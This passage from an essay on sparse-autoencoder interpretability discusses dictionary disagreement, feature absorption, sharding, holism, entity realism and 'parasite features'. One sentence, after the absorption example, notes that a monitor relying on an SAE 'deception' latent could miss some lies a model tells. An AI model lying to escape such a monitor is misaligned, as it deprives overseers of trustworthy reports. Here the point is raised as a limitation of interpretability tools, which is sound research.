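Researchers also get different items if they change the size of the dictionary. An item for words starting with "L" may split into one for capitals and one for lower case, which does little harm because both are accurate. Leask and colleagues looked for more serious differences among GPT-2 SAEs that had from 768 to 98,304 items. They inserted items from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. For example, an SAE with 1,536 items had one for the phrase "make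 sure", while the closest item in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

Leask and colleagues found that the items in larger SAEs could be partly broken down into simpler ones. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 items. An item for Albert Einstein broke down into items for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The simpler items accounted for 55% of the variation in the directions.

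The sparsity penalty explains why SAEs learn such combinations. Suppose a model stores "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions $b$ and $s$, each of length 1. For a blue square, the penalties (activity times length, scaled by $\lambda$) are:

$$\text{two separate items: } \lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda, \qquad \text{one combined item: } \lambda\,\|b+s\| = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$$

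The reconstruction is equally good in both cases. With three colours and three shapes, a large SAE can therefore do better by representing the nine colour-shape combinations than by representing the six individual colours and shapes.

The same saving can leave gaps in a general item, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls *absorption*. In an SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B, one item seemed to stand for "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short". A more specific item for "short" activated instead. Its direction included a component of the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as large as the general item's, but the specific item was about five times as active. Removing the specific item greatly weakened the model's preference for "S" when it was asked for the first letter of "short", but had no significant effect if the researchers first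 took the spelling component out of the item's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published.

On the four-way division, the SAE latent's failure to activate on "short" looks like misrepresentation, but the error was in the SAE's description of the model, not in the model itself. A probe could read the first letter from the model's activations, and the model could name it. A monitor that relied on a "deception" latent could miss some lies in the same way, even if the model's activations marked them clearly.

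### Mixed and duplicated items

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 SAEs to see whether the most active items are also the clearest. They ranked items by *dominance*, an item's average share of the total activity:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

They then gave a language model each item's label and asked it to rank three passages by how active the item was in each. Guessing would succeed one time in six. The model was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of items and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven SAE designs. But we would hope for higher accuracy on the dominant items, since they contribute most to any explanation of what the model is doing.

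Dominant items also had more near-duplicates. In the median SAE, an item in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many as the average active item. Some of these duplicates are active in different places but have similar effects, which Zhang and Wang call *feature sharding*. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one item was active on "the" 316 times and another was active on possessives such as "whose" 57 times, with only 7 activations in common. But adding either item's direction to the activations changed the model's scores for possible next words in nearly the same way, with a cosine of 0.94 between the two sets of changes. These items are two features if we count by what activates them, but arguably one if we count by what they do.

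### Whether a feature has its content alone

All this may be less surprising if features don't have meanings on their own. *Holism* is the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) argues that language models fit this view, because they place words near others with similar meanings. Two models can use different numbers of dimensions and still give a word the same neighbours.

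SAEs seem to suggest instead that the meaning of "king" is made up of parts such as "royal" and "male". Grindrod replies that being able to rebuild activations from a set of items doesn't make those items parts of a meaning. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical, and we could rebuild many words from the same few columns, but the columns wouldn't be parts of what the words mean.

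Actual SAE items don't look much like basic parts of meaning either. In one small model, four items account for most of the activity on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. They respond to forms of "grow", to words ending in "-ing", to words that lead up to "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body. The item for "grow" supplies almost all of the word's meaning. Grindrod concludes that features are no more basic than words and belong in the same network of neighbours. A coffee feature would then get its content partly from being near "tea" and "breakfast", so we couldn't say what it means without considering the rest of the network.

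Disagreement between SAEs is only a minor problem for this view, since a direction has the same neighbouring words whichever SAE found it. But a network needs separate points, and between any two directions there is always a third. Grindrod answers that we shouldn't expect anything meaningful halfway between a feature for salt and one for air conditioning. That may be true of human meanings, but it is weak evidence about a model's meanings. The unstable items that Gerasimov and colleagues found suggest that in some regions many directions serve equally well.

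*Eliminative structuralism* is more radical. It holds that only structures exist and that individual things are just positions in them. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) compares this to research that describes a network's circuits and attention patterns while playing down individual units. On the eliminative view, it is a mistake to ask which features a model really has. Neither view settles what a feature refers to, because two networks of meanings could match exactly and still be about different things, as the "water" thoughts of Putnam's two thinkers are.

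### Electrons and steering

Defenders of features can reply that steering works. In 1983 the philosophers Ian Hacking and Nancy Cartwright proposed *entity realism*, the view that we can be justified in believing in electrons without believing that our theories about them are true. The belief is justified because physicists routinely use electrons to produce effects in other things. Hacking had seen an experiment in which physicists sprayed electrons and positrons onto a metal sphere, and wrote, "if you can spray them, then they are real." By the same reasoning, if researchers can use a feature to predict and change what a model writes, it is real at its own level, even if the strong feature hypothesis is false.

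This is a good answer to the complaint that features are not atomic. Atomic nuclei are real although they have parts. It is less convincing when two dictionaries disagree. Suppose one SAE has separate items for "blue" and "square" and another has a single item for "blue square". Steering with the combined item by an amount $a$ adds

$$a(b+s) = ab + as$$

to the activations, which is exactly what steering with both simple items would add. Both dictionaries pass Hacking's test with the same effects, so the test can't tell us whether the model has one unit here or two. Electrons are different because their charge comes in fixed amounts, and physicists can't spray half an electron. Researchers can steer along any direction they like.

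A defender could reasonably accept both dictionaries, as we accept that counties and postal districts are both real divisions of a country. The defender would then have to give up the idea of a single correct list of features.

Manipulation can also succeed when the model doesn't use the supposed feature at all. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, treat a feature as having two sides, what determines its value and what its value does. They imagine adding a neuron to a model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The model also has a direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. Now take the diagonal between the two. With invented numbers, let the first coordinate be gender (−1 for "the man", +1 for "the woman") and the second be number (−0.5 for singular), and suppose the model writes "are"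 when the second is above zero. Copying the diagonal's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man gives

$$(-1, -0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)$$

and the model writes "are" after "the man". It looks as if the model uses gender to choose the verb. Sutter and colleagues call such a direction a *parasite feature*. In this example the model's ordinary behaviour would expose the mistake, because it still writes "is" after "the woman". That would be harder to notice if all the women in the test sentences were plural.

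Sutter and colleagues found parasite features in real models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. Their method searches for directions that pass intervention tests, so the result shows that such tests can mislead, but not how often SAE items mislead.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, propose a stricter test that uses only values a feature takes on ordinary inputs. They copy its value from an input that produces some behaviour into a matched input that doesn't, and calculate how much of the behaviour comes with it:

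$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\text{change in behaviour after copying the value}}{\text{ordinary difference between the two inputs}}$$

The researchers tried this on a published item in Gemma 2 2B that is active on names the model doesn't know. Steering strongly with the item made the model decline to answer questions, but values within the item's normal range barely changed how often the model declined. The test worked much better on a set of 147 items for singular and plural subjects in Pythia-70M. Copying their values reproduced much of the difference in verbs between singular and plural subjects, even for nouns not used to choose the items. The size of the effect depended on how the researchers wrote the values into the model.

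This restriction makes entity realism more plausible because it excludes effects that appear only at unnatural strengths. But the successful case is evidence about what the 147 items do together, and another dictionary might produce the same effect with a different set.

Even the dictionary that did best on every test might be wrong. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, applies Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument to methods that match neurons to a fixed list of concepts. The best explanation on a list may be false, because the true one may not be on it. Comparisons between SAEs have a similar limit, because every SAE describes activations as a sum of directions.

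### Three tests of the word "feature"

None of these works applies the tests of reference to the word "feature", so the conclusions here are inferences. On the simple causal test, the word refers to whatever caused the regular patterns that led researchers to introduce it. Something did cause them, so the word refers, but on this test it applies just as well to items from a network with random weights. If we also require the examples to share something that explains their similarities, the stable items are better candidates. So many SAEs find them probably because training made those directions important to the model. On this stricter test, the word refers to structure the model has learned, though researchers who treat every SAE item as a separate unit of the model are wrong about what that structure is like. J. J. Thomson similarly referred to electrons despite being wrong about what they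 were like.

The result of the descriptive test depends on the description. If a feature has to belong to a unique and complete set of atomic units, each with one nameable meaning, nothing found so far fits. The word then probably fails to refer, though this is not certain, because SAEs also missed the real features in the artificial data. If a feature is any internal unit that researchers can intervene on, everything on Joshi and colleagues' list fits, but so does a random direction. An intermediate description is "a pattern that tracks some property and that the model uses at its ordinary values". Some patterns fit this, but more than one dictionary may supply them, in which case Lewis's requirement that exactly one set of things fill the roles would still not be met.

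On the functional test, a pattern counts as a feature only if the rest of the model uses it. The directions for "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT qualify, and so do the items for singular and plural, at least as a group. The item for unknown names doesn't qualify as the model's reason for declining to answer, though it may have some other function. The word "feature" is therefore like "dephlogisticated air", which on Kitcher's account refers on some occasions and not on others. A researcher who writes "the coffee feature" may be referring to something real in the model even if no complete list of the model's features exists.
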